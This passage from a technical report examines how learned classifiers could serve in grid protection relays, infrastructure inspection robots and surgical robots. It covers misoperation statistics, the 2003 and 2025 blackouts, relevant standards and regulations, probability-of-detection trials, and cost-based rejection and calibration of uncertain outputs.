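Voting among three relays improves both properties, but this assumes that the relays err independently. Three copies of one learned classifier would make the same errors on the same measurements, so their vote would be no better than a single relay. Even classifiers with different designs may share errors if trained on the same data.

If a learned relay rejects its own output as too uncertain, the breaker must still be either closed, which has the same effect as the output "no fault", or open, which has the same effect as "fault". Designers can leave the decision to a backup relay, but backup relays often disconnect a larger part of the network. They also usually wait a few tenths of a second to give the main relay time to act, and any fault current continues to flow during that delay.

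The saw's designers could make the blade stop whenever an output was missing. On a grid, the less harmful default depends on the current state of the network. An unnecessary trip may inconvenience nobody if neighbouring lines have spare capacity, but it can overload them if they are already full.

### How often relays fail

NERC defines a misoperation as a protection system failing to trip, tripping too slowly or tripping unnecessarily. NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the number of protection system operations. *NERC's 2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives the counts for North America.

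| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

In the last quarter of 2025, the western region recorded 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, according to its reliability organisation, WECC. In 2024 the rate was 4.3% in Texas but 12.3% in the north-east, where flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment added misoperations. A fall in the number of operations there, partly due to better conditions, raised the rate further.

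Human mistakes accounted for 43% of misoperations in 2024, and incorrect settings alone for 26%. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips are by far the most common kind of misoperation. This is partly a design choice, because letting any one of several relays open the breaker favours dependability. Misoperations also accompany many larger disturbances. At least one occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024, although it did not necessarily cause the event.

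These rates are not comparable with a classifier's error rate, because they leave out the times when a relay correctly did nothing. North America's roughly 30,000 high-voltage circuits averaged less than one operation each in 2024. A learned relay that classified its measurements 60 times a second would make about 5.2 million decisions a day, almost all of them with no fault present. If it wrongly output "fault" once in a million decisions, and each one opened the breaker, it would cause about five needless trips a day. Requiring several consecutive outputs to agree would reduce that number, but would also slow the response to real faults. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives for this reason.

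### August 2003: an overload that looked like a fault

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees. This caused real faults, so relays correctly disconnected the lines. The power shifted to smaller lines, which then failed one after another. Just before 16:06, a relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although it had no fault.

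Sammis–Star had a distance relay, which divides the voltage by the current to obtain the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so their ratio, Z, falls, and it falls further when the fault is closer to the relay. The relay trips at once for a low Z, which indicates a fault on its own line. For a somewhat higher Z, in the outer range called zone 3, it waits a second or more and then trips as a backup, in case the relay on a neighbouring line has failed.

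The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out the phase angle between voltage and current, which real relays also use. Suppose zone 3 covers any impedance up to 70 ohms.

| Situation | Voltage | Current | Impedance | Relay output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200 kV | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | No fault |
| Fault on a neighbouring line | 150 kV | 2,500 A | 60 ohms | Fault |
| Heavy overload, no fault | 180 kV | 2,600 A | 69 ohms | Fault |

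By 16:05 Sammis–Star was carrying more than its emergency rating at a depressed voltage, and its impedance had fallen into zone 3. The relay worked as designed, but it could not distinguish an extreme load from a distant fault by measuring impedance. The same thing then happened on other lines, and the collapse was essentially complete within about seven minutes.

The relay's error was a functional insufficiency and involved no learned component. The relay applied one threshold that an engineer had chosen. A learned classifier could use more measurements, such as how quickly the impedance changes, because a fault lowers it abruptly and an overload usually lowers it gradually. But its training data would have to include extreme overloads, which are rare and so seldom recorded.

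In the control room, the utility's alarm software had stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators did not know this and took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. This omission failure misled them as much as a wrong output would have. According to the task force, shedding about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had almost an hour to do so after the first of the three lines failed, but they did not understand the state of their network.

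NERC later adopted PRC-023, a standard on how much load a line relay must tolerate without tripping. Under one of its main criteria, the relay must not trip at 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating when the voltage is 85% of normal. If the line in the example is rated at 2,000 amperes, the relay must tolerate 3,000 amperes at 170 kV, or 57 ohms. Reducing the reach of zone 3 to less than 57 ohms would stop the relay from tripping for the overload at 69 ohms, but the relay would also miss the neighbouring fault at 60 ohms. The rule trades some dependability for security, so the utility needs another way to detect distant faults. Ndusorouwa reports that NERC was still waiting in July 2026 for approval of guidance to clarify the criteria.

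### April 2025: when disconnections reinforce each other

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026). In a final report published by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), a 49-member expert panel attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and rapid reductions in output and disconnections of generators in Spain.

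The trade publication Digital Substation describes how the blackout unfolded. Calculations that morning had shown that the network could survive the loss of any single element. The first generators disconnected at 12:32. More than 700 megawatts of solar generation then disconnected in the Badajoz region in a single event, and almost 1,000 megawatts more followed across five provinces within two seconds. More generators tripped as the voltage on the 400 kV network rose above 435 kV. Spain lost its connections to Morocco and France, automatic load shedding did not stop the collapse, and the blackout was complete by 12:33:29.

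Overvoltage can destroy equipment, so each plant has a reason to disconnect when the voltage passes its limit. However, many of these plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage. When they disconnected, this absorption stopped and transmission lines were left more lightly loaded, both of which raise voltage. Load shedding corrects a shortage of power but tends to raise the voltage, so it can make the problem worse.

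A simplified model shows how the disconnections can spread. Ten plants disconnect at limits of 435, 436 and so on up to 444 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. At 434 kV all ten stay connected. If a small disturbance raises the voltage to 435 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage reaches 437 kV. The next two plants then disconnect, which raises it to 441 kV, and the other seven soon follow. Every plant measured the voltage accurately and applied its limit correctly. If each disconnection had raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, only the first plant would have disconnected.

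The real event was more complicated than the model. Power Peak Digest, summarising the panel's earlier factual report, notes that protection systems caused some of the first trips, while others were still unexplained at that stage. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists protection settings among the root causes in the final report. Some plants may therefore have disconnected too early, or correctly followed a limit that was badly chosen.

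A learned component did not cause the Iberian blackout either. In 2003 a relay misread the state of its own line, whereas in 2025 many devices could read their local voltage correctly and still contribute to the collapse, because none of them measured how its disconnection would affect the others. A learned component that reproduced each plant's limit perfectly would not have changed the outcome. To find this danger, developers would have to test many copies of the component together on a simulated network.

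Consumers can create the same pattern. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Hargrave, 2026) describes a fault on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. Relays cleared it within four cycles, about 67 milliseconds. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line contributed to six voltage dips. Control logic at about 60 data centres counted the dips and switched the centres to batteries after the first and to their own generators after the third. Staff then had to reconnect them to the grid by hand. The grid lost 1,151 megawatts of demand, but its frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and no blackout followed. The logic protected each data centre, but nobody had designed it to account for all of them together. According to the American Public Power Association, data centres dropped more than 1,000 megawatts on two occasions in 2025.

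### What the rules require

Grid companies in the United States must follow NERC's reliability standards once the federal energy regulator approves them. The standards mostly specify what equipment must achieve and rarely how it must work. PRC-004 requires owners to investigate misoperations and correct their causes, and PRC-005 requires them to maintain and test protection systems.

Hargrave reports that three newer standards took effect on 1 October 2026. PRC-024-4 covers the voltage and frequency protection settings of conventional generators. PRC-029-1 requires solar plants, batteries and other equipment that connects through power electronics to stay connected during specified disturbances, which addresses the kind of cascade seen in Spain. Industry approved PRC-029-1 on the fourth ballot, after only 25% support on the first. PRC-030-1 requires owners of this equipment to analyse and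 correct unexpected changes in output. All three would apply to a plant with a learned controller, but none describes how to test the controller beforehand.

IEC 61511 applies IEC 61508 to safety systems in the process industries, such as those that shut down a gas or chemical plant. It keeps the safety system separate from the ordinary control system, which can be credited with reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. The boiler in the earlier example needed its risk reduced by a factor of 500. A learned controller in the ordinary control system could be credited with a factor of ten if it was independent of whatever raised the pressure. The separate safety system would have to provide the remaining factor of 50, which corresponds to level 1. Developers who wanted to put the learned component in the safety system itself would generally have to meet the software requirements of IEC 61508,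 which do not suit learned components.

IEC 61513 covers instruments and control systems important to safety in nuclear power plants. It requires several layers of defence, as well as protection against common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Related standards impose their strictest software requirements on functions such as emergency reactor shutdown, and call for that software to behave predictably. Using identical learned classifiers in all the channels of a shutdown system would be hard to justify, because one gap in the training data could make every channel fail.

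The EU's AI Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water as high-risk, with requirements applying from December 2027. Its recitals describe these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned relay fits this description fairly well. A program that chooses how to switch lines is harder to classify because its main purpose is to operate the grid, but its failure could still endanger people. A demand forecast that only informs operators is less likely to qualify.

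CISA's guidance is voluntary but more specific about operation. It recommends that companies limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation, and first test AI systems away from working equipment. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A person can realistically be involved in control-room decisions, since operators in 2003 had almost an hour to respond, but not when a relay must act within a few cycles. CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

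### Where no standard applies yet

CISA notes that existing AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. *NERC's Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy, focuses on how AI could benefit reliability. Neither this submission nor the working group's planned paper on relays is a standard.

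The gap is easiest to see with a learned relay. An engineer can check a conventional relay against PRC-023 by comparing its impedance setting with a formula. A learned relay may have no such setting, so the engineer would have to test it on a large sample of voltages, currents and phase angles, and the standard does not specify how large. After a misoperation, PRC-004 would require the owner to find the cause. The owner could then retrain the relay, but NERC's standards do not specify how to show that the new version still detects every fault the old one did.

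A similar gap exists for control room software that recommends or carries out switching. Conventional software already fails there. NERC counted 42 significant failures of energy management systems in 2024, 27 of which left operators with no monitoring or no control. None led to a loss of generation, lines or customer load. NERC recommends that testing provide an assurance case for such software "under both known and unknown conditions". For a learned component, the company would have to decide for itself which unknown conditions to simulate and how many wrong actions to accept.

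## Inspection robots: missed defects and unsafe movement

Robots that inspect boilers, bridges and pipelines supply information about damage, which engineers use to decide whether to repair a structure, restrict its use or leave it in service. The robots seldom control the equipment they examine, so their errors do not trip a breaker or start a blackout.

Crawlers carry cameras or ultrasonic probes, some clinging to steel tanks with magnets and others driving through pipes. Legged robots walk around refineries and substations, climb stairs, read gauges and look for leaks. Drones photograph bridges, power lines and turbine blades, while underwater vehicles examine dams, ship hulls and offshore pipelines.

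An inspection robot can use learned components to classify the asset (the structure or equipment under inspection), for example by labelling each image "crack" or "no crack". It can also use them to classify its surroundings, so that it can avoid people and edges.

| | Classifying the asset | Classifying the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | "No crack" for a cracked weld | "Clear path" for a person or an edge |
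| Time before harm | Often months or years | Seconds |
| Who notices the error | Possibly nobody | Usually anyone nearby |
| Safe default | Ask a person to examine the weld | Stop, if the robot can |

Stopping is safer for some inspection robots than for others. A magnetic crawler can stop on a wall and stay there, but a drone has to keep flying, and under a steel bridge it may have neither a satellite signal nor a reliable compass. A legged robot that stops halfway up a staircase can fall on anyone behind it.

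### A crack that stayed in view for years

A missed crack can leave a structure less protected than if nobody had inspected it. When a classifier labels a cracked weld "no crack", the structure at first carries its load as before, and the report looks just like a correct one. The error may then go unnoticed until the next inspection, which may be years away. American road bridges, for example, normally have a routine inspection every two years. In the meantime, an engineer who reads the report may cancel a closer examination by hand, lengthen the interval to the next inspection or lift a weight limit.

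The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi between Arkansas and Memphis, Tennessee. On 11 May 2021 inspectors found a fracture in one of its main steel beams, and the bridge stayed closed until 2 August, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. A contractor's drone had filmed the damage in May 2019. According to Roads & Bridges' *Arkansas DOT confirms failure in I-40 bridge inspection process*, the drone crew was there to inspect the cables and the upper part of the bridge, which are above the beam. The Drive's *Obvious Crack Visible In Closed I-40 Bridge as Far Back as 2016* describes a kayaker's photograph from August 2016 in which the crack already runs more than halfway up the beam, but routine inspections in 2019 and 2020 missed it.

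State officials first said that the fracture had not been there at the last inspection, in September 2020, according to ENR's *Beam Fracture on Closed Mississippi River Bridge*. The clean report therefore misled people even after the crack was found. Arkansas fired the leader of the inspection team, who had missed the crack when reviewing both the 2019 and 2020 inspections, according to Equipment World's *Inspector Fired After Cracked Beam Led to Closed Mississippi River Bridge* (2021). However, the crack may not have been visible on every visit. Lauren Linderman, a civil engineer at the University of Minnesota, told the television station WREG that cracks sometimes close under load.

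The bridge's inspectors missed this crack. The drone crew had come to inspect the cables, but a classifier that processed all their footage might have flagged the beam, and someone would then have had to act on the alarm. If its developers had trained it only on cables, its output for the beam would have been as doubtful as the saw classifier's output for a brown glove.

### What false alarms cost

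About 12,500 trucks a day used the bridge before it closed, and the detour delayed some drivers by up to two hours, according to the Arkansas station THV11. A false alarm that closed such a bridge would cause the same delays until engineers had checked the beam.

Most false alarms are less harmful than missed defects, but there can be many of them because most of any structure is sound. Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 welds, 10 of which are cracked. A classifier that detects 90% of the cracked welds and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones would raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. If technicians have to climb to each flagged weld, they will find nothing on about 22 of every 23 climbs, and they may start to check less carefully or ignore alarms.

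Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the classifier reports a crack, but the classifier will then miss more cracks. For signals from a probe, according to AFGROW, a publisher of crack-growth software and guidance, engineers usually choose a threshold that detects cracks of the required size while keeping the number of extra indications acceptable.

### Probability of detection and the 29 of 29 rule

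Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a detection rate means little without a crack size. Engineers therefore plot the probability of detection (POD) against size. One common form of curve, here with invented parameters, is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (2 / a)^3.17)

where a is the length of the crack in millimetres.

| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
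| 4 mm | 90% |
| 8 mm | 99% |

Engineers call the crack length with a 90% probability of detection a90, which is 4 mm in this example. To obtain the detection curve, they run the inspection system on specimens with cracks of known sizes and fit the curve to its hits and misses, or to the strength of its signals. Because other specimens would have given a slightly different curve, they also calculate a more cautious length, a90/95, which might be 5 mm. If many teams repeated the trial, about 95% of them would obtain an a90/95 at least as large as the true a90. Designers can then assume that a 5 mm crack remains after every inspection, and schedule the next inspection before such a crack could grow to a dangerous size.

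The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), also called MIL-HDBK-1823A, explains how to run these trials for engines, airframes and ground vehicles. It is for guidance only, and a contractor may ignore any contract clause that cites it as a requirement. One of its examples combines results from four different engine disks into a curve that gives an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm) but represents none of the disks. A developer who combined images of sunlit and shaded bridges could make the same mistake.

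A simpler kind of trial tests only one crack size. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an aerospace inspector may have to show at least 90% detection with 95% confidence for a critical size. The usual way is to present 29 cracks of that size and require the inspector to find them all. An inspector who finds exactly 90% of such cracks would pass with a probability of

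0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

which is just below 5%. With 28 cracks the probability would be 0.052, slightly too high. A trial that allows one miss needs 46 cracks.

Good inspectors often fail the test. One who finds 95% of the cracks has a 23% chance of passing, and one who finds 98% has a 56% chance. Weak inspectors can also pass if they try often enough. If a company tests ten versions of a classifier on fresh sets of 29 cracks, and each version finds only 90%, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes.

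The 29 cracks must also be separate trials. Twenty-nine photographs of one crack resemble each other too closely to count.

A detection trial also needs a test on defect-free material, because a program that answered "crack" to every image would pass a trial that used only cracked samples. In *Pass-Fail Testing*, Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) note that performance standards for detectors often specify both a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm, each at a stated level of confidence.

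### What changes when the inspector is a learned model

In industries such as nuclear power, operators must qualify an inspection method before they rely on it. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), from a European network of nuclear inspection specialists, bases qualification on a technical justification (a written body of evidence) and practical trials. The 2026 edition also lists the network's practice on learned models, ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). It was written for nuclear plants, but its principles can apply to other inspections.

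A conventional justification relies largely on physics. For example, a crack tilted away from an ultrasonic probe reflects less sound back to it. If the system finds the most tilted cracks, engineers can argue that it will also find easier ones, so a few difficult specimens can represent the whole range. This argument is weaker for a learned model, which could find a severely tilted crack but miss an easier one of a kind that was rare in its training data. ENIQ therefore expects more experimental evidence for learned models and suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases.

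Conventional qualification uses open trials, with known flaws, to test the procedure and blind trials to test the person who carries it out. For a learned model, ENIQ instead recommends one blind trial on data that played no part in the model's development. The trial can include flaws smaller than those the system has to find, to show how much margin it has. The model must be frozen, meaning that it no longer learns. A company may train a second copy on data from new inspections, but it cannot use that copy's results until the copy has also been qualified.

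ENIQ considers four ways of using a model. The model can check data that a human analyst assesses separately, flag suspicious areas while the analyst still examines everything, select which areas the analyst examines, or replace the analyst. It needs qualification in all four cases, because even a supposedly separate check can influence the analyst. The risk rises sharply when the analyst examines only the areas the model selects, because nobody will see a crack the model missed.

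Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* keeps qualified people responsible for the outcome of non-destructive examination (NDE), which is inspection that leaves the part intact. This responsibility has little practical value for areas that no person has examined, unless the qualified people can judge the evidence about the model.

The main advantage of a frozen model is consistency. Even experienced inspectors vary from day to day, whereas ENIQ expects a model to perform in the field as it did in the trial. But a frozen model also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a crack will go through two inspections before it becomes dangerous, each with a 90% probability of detection (POD). If the misses are independent, 1% of such cracks escape both inspections, but if the model misses the same cracks both times, 10% do. The Department of Defense's handbook lists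 the belief that repeated inspections improve POD as a common misconception.

Distribution shift, for example from a new camera or fresh paint, can still make a frozen model perform worse in the field than in its trial. ENIQ recommends monitoring the rate of false alarms, because sound areas far outnumber flaws and false alarms will probably be the first sign that a model is getting worse. The rate rises if the change makes sound areas look suspicious. But a dirty lens could blur cracks and sound areas alike, so that the model detects fewer cracks and also raises fewer false alarms. An unexplained fall in false alarms therefore deserves as much attention as a rise.

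Developers of learned models often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of flaws detected against the false alarm rate as the detection threshold changes. ENIQ accepts it as one possible measure. The Department of Defense's handbook lists two deficiencies, which are that the prevalence of flaws matters and that the curve cannot account for their size. A model tested mainly on long cracks could have an excellent ROC curve and still miss short ones, so a POD curve is the better basis for setting inspection intervals.

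### Assurance after the first approval

*Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023), a recommended practice from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes how to learn enough about a system's properties and behaviour to be confident that it will meet expectations. In a slide presentation, DNV's Hafver (2025) lists distributed responsibility among the difficulties and proposes modularity as the solution. On an inspection drone, for instance, different companies may supply the aircraft, the camera and the crack classifier. Each could then assure its own part, but someone would still have to show that the classifier works with that camera.

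DNV's certificates are normally valid for three to five years. When it launched the practice, DNV argued that each new data point could invalidate such a certificate for an AI system. This is true only of systems that keep learning, and ENIQ avoids the problem by freezing the model. But a frozen model's inputs still change as structures corrode and operators replace cameras. In a 2026 position paper, DNV called for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. This advice is sound for frozen models too, although DNV sells assurance services and so benefits from it.

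### Rules for safe movement

None of the trials above tested whether the robot would collide with a person. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, sets safety requirements for industrial robots in Part 1 and for their installation in workplaces in Part 2. It deals mainly with robot arms and excludes airborne and underwater uses, so it has limited use for most inspection robots.

ISO 13849 applies more widely, to the parts of a machine's control system that perform safety functions. It grades these parts by performance level, from a to e, with e the strictest. As with ASILs for cars, the required level depends on severity, exposure and whether people can avoid the harm. Suppose a legged robot could seriously injure a worker on a walkway. If workers are seldom there and can step aside, the function that stops the robot needs level c. If they cannot step aside, it needs level d, or level e if they are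 also there often.

Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. As in IEC 61508, this figure covers hardware failures, not functional insufficiencies such as a classifier labelling a crouching welder "pipe". Designers can avoid this problem by using a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot and the learned component only to plan the route. The scanner reacts to any object within a set distance, whatever its class, so the robot also stops for harmless objects such as tall grass.

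ISO (2022) is a technical report on machine learning in machinery. It excludes AI in safety sensors and other safety-related parts of the control system, so it could help with a machine-learned route planner but not with a machine-learned person detector.

An inspection robot must not ignite explosive gas. Site operators divide areas where such gas may occur into zones. In zone 0, it is present continuously or for long periods. In zone 1, it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation, and in zone 2 it is unlikely and would last only briefly. EU law requires equipment suited to each zone, and designers meet this requirement by limiting surface temperatures and containing or preventing sparks. This protection does not depend on a classifier, so a robot built for zone 1 can misclassify gas-filled air as clean without igniting it. But a robot built only for zone 2 could ignite gas if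 it mistakes its position and enters zone 1.

European drone rules sort flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. In the open category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, and the pilot must normally keep it in sight, within 120 metres of the ground and away from crowds. Inspecting a long power line beyond the pilot's sight usually falls in the specific category, for which the operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. These rules reduce the chance that a drone injures someone, but they do not require a test of whether it can find a cracked insulator.

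### The EU Machinery Regulation and "self-evolving" components

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) will apply to crawlers and legged robots from 20 January 2027. According to its recitals, it excludes means of transport by air but still covers machinery mounted on them. It could therefore cover a drone-mounted arm that presses a probe against a wall, even though the drone itself comes under aviation law.

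The regulation adds requirements for autonomous mobile machinery. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery makers' association CEMA, explains that such a machine must travel safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. A machine with a remote supervisor must send that person information and alerts, and must let them stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

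Other provisions in the annex to the European Union's regulation cover machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. For all machines, if a component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. This last rule covers omission failures, such as a person detector that stops sending output, but not content failures, in which the output is wrong.

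Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour are in the regulation's strictest group, which a notified body must always assess. If the manufacturer builds the learned safety system into the robot, the notified body assesses only that system. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company that could gain business from a broad reading, argues that the term covers most trained models, including those that no longer learn, because training gives them complex and unpredictable behaviour. The regulation's wording better supports a narrower reading that excludes models that no longer learn. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and the behaviour of a frozen model does not evolve after sale.

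The dispute matters less for a frozen person detector. Devices that detect people are in the second group, where self-assessment depends on harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record concerns that existing standards cover the AI requirements only in part. Until standards cover them fully, a notified body will probably have to take part under either reading. The definition matters more for a learned edge detector that keeps a crawler from falling off a tank roof onto someone. Under the narrower reading, this detector may belong to neither group, in which case the manufacturer could assess it alone.

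The Commission's guide to the regulation may settle some of this, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, the first four chapters of the Commission's guide have been published, but the editorial group had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

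These machinery rules probably do not govern the crack classifier, because the regulation addresses risks that come from the machine, and a crawler that misses a crack injures nobody by its own movement. The AI Act may still apply. IBF Solutions points out that a system can be high-risk under Annex III even though machinery has moved out of the Act's direct requirements. The annex covers safety components in the supply of gas, so a classifier for gas pipelines could qualify. A classifier for bridges is a weaker candidate, because for roads the annex refers to the management and operation of traffic.

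## How a system decides to reject an uncertain classification

Rejecting uncertain classifications prevents some errors but creates work for people, so designers have to decide how uncertain an output must be to justify rejecting it. If an inspection robot withholds a doubtful crack label, a technician may have to climb the bridge to check, and if a surgical robot withholds a doubtful tissue label, the surgeon has to stop and look.

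### Deriving the rule from costs

Suppose a correct output costs nothing, acting on a wrong one costs C_e, and a rejection costs C_r. Let p be the probability that the highest-scoring class is the right one. Accepting the output then costs (1 − p) × C_e on average, while rejecting it costs C_r whatever the right class is. Rejection is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_e is greater than C_r, which gives the rule

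reject if p < 1 − C_r / C_e

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes this rule as optimal. If the probabilities are right, no other rule leaves fewer errors for the same share of rejected outputs.

If cutting the wrong tube during an operation is 1,000 times as bad as a short pause in which the surgeon checks, the robot should cut only when the probability p that it has identified the right tube is above a threshold of 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999. At p = 0.99, the expected harm from cutting is 10 times that of pausing, so the robot should pause. If the same robot sorts images for the surgeon's report, an error might be only five times as bad as asking the surgeon a question. The threshold is then 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and the robot should accept a label with p = 0.9.

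Some errors within a task can also be more serious than others. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes a more general form of the rule that accounts for this. The system calculates the expected loss for each possible output and selects the output with the lowest, but rejects it if that loss is greater than the loss from a rejection. In the gallbladder removal described earlier, let q be the probability that the tube in view is the bile duct, which must stay intact, and let the loss from a rejection be 1.

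| Output | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Accept when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cystic duct" (cut it) | 1,000 | 1,000 × q | q is at most 0.001 |
| "Bile duct" (leave it) | 5 | 5 × (1 − q) | q is at least 0.8 |

Between these limits the robot should reject. It needs 99.9% certainty to cut but only 80% certainty to leave the tube alone.

Rejecting a classification is useful only if it triggers an action that no class already triggers. On the saw from the earlier examples, a rejection and the output "hand" both stop the blade, so the designers could get the same result without a monitor by making the classifier output "hand" at a lower score. Rejection is more useful in the surgical robot, where it triggers a third action, a check by the surgeon.

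Costs are often hard to state, for instance when errors injure patients and rejections take up a surgeon's time. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives. A developer can limit the error rate among accepted outputs and accept as many as possible within that limit, or fix the share of outputs to accept and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as the cost rule, which is to rank inputs by the expected cost of acting on them and reject those above a threshold. An uncertainty score therefore has to put inputs in the right order, but its exact values matter less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

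### Calibration

The cost rule needs the true probability p, but a system has only the classifier's score. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8.

The rule is most sensitive to bad calibration where errors are most costly. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of the outputs it scores at 0.999. At the 1 to 1,000 cost ratio, accepting one of these outputs costs 20 on average, compared with 1 for rejecting it, yet the rule accepts them all. At the 1 to 5 ratio, accepting one costs only 0.1 on average, so the same miscalibration does no harm.

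Developers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group outputs with similar scores, take the difference between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. In the example, the group with scores of 0.999 is right 98% of the time, a difference of 0.019. A classifier can therefore have a small calibration error even if its highest-scoring outputs are wrong 20 times as often as their scores imply.

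The most widely used correction is temperature scaling. A neural network first computes a raw number z_k for each class k and then converts these numbers into scores:

score of class k = exp(z_k / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j

The temperature T is normally 1. If the classifier is overconfident, developers choose a larger T, which brings the scores closer together. With two classes whose raw numbers differ by 6.9, the top score is 0.999 at T = 1 and 0.97 at T = 2. At T = 2, a threshold of 0.999 would reject almost all such outputs.

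Recalibration does little to separate right outputs from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that a correction which preserves the order of the confidence scores does not change which inputs the system rejects first. If a developer sets the system to reject the most uncertain 10% of inputs, it rejects the same 10% before and after the correction. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. Calibration helps a developer set a threshold based on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection, but an error with one of the highest confidence scores usually still has one after recalibration.

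Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and that separate thresholds can do better. They would help, for example, if a classifier were overconfident about arteries but not about fat.

### Counting errors and rejections

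In a hypothetical example, a classifier makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A safety monitor rejects 400 of the wrong decisions, but also 950 of the correct ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,550 | 100 | 8,650 |
| Rejected | 950 | 400 | 1,350 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The symbols below mostly follow Khokhar and colleagues.

| Quantity | Symbol or formula | Example |
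|---|---|---|
| Misclassification probability without the monitor | ε | 5% |
| Probability of rejecting a wrong output | φ_m | 4% |
| Probability of rejecting a correct output | φ_c | 9.5% |
| Rejection probability | φ = φ_m + φ_c | 13.5% |
| Residual misclassification probability | ε_w = ε − φ_m | 1% |
| Monitor sensitivity | φ_m / ε | 80% |
| Retention | (1 − ε − φ_c) / (1 − ε) | 90% |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | ε_w / (1 − φ) | 1.2% |

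The residual misclassification probability is the 100 remaining errors divided by all 10,000 decisions, while the error rate among accepted outputs is the same 100 errors divided by the 8,650 accepted outputs. The difference matters when a monitor rejects many outputs. If it rejected 13.5% of outputs at random, the residual misclassification probability would fall from 5% to about 4.3%, but the error rate among accepted outputs would stay at 5%. A perfect monitor would reject all 500 wrong outputs and no others.

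Sensitivity weights all errors equally, as accuracy does. If the classifier mistook the bile duct for the cystic duct in 50 of the 500 errors, all 50 could be among the 100 that the monitor misses. Developers therefore need to know the monitor's sensitivity to each dangerous confusion as well as to all errors together.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

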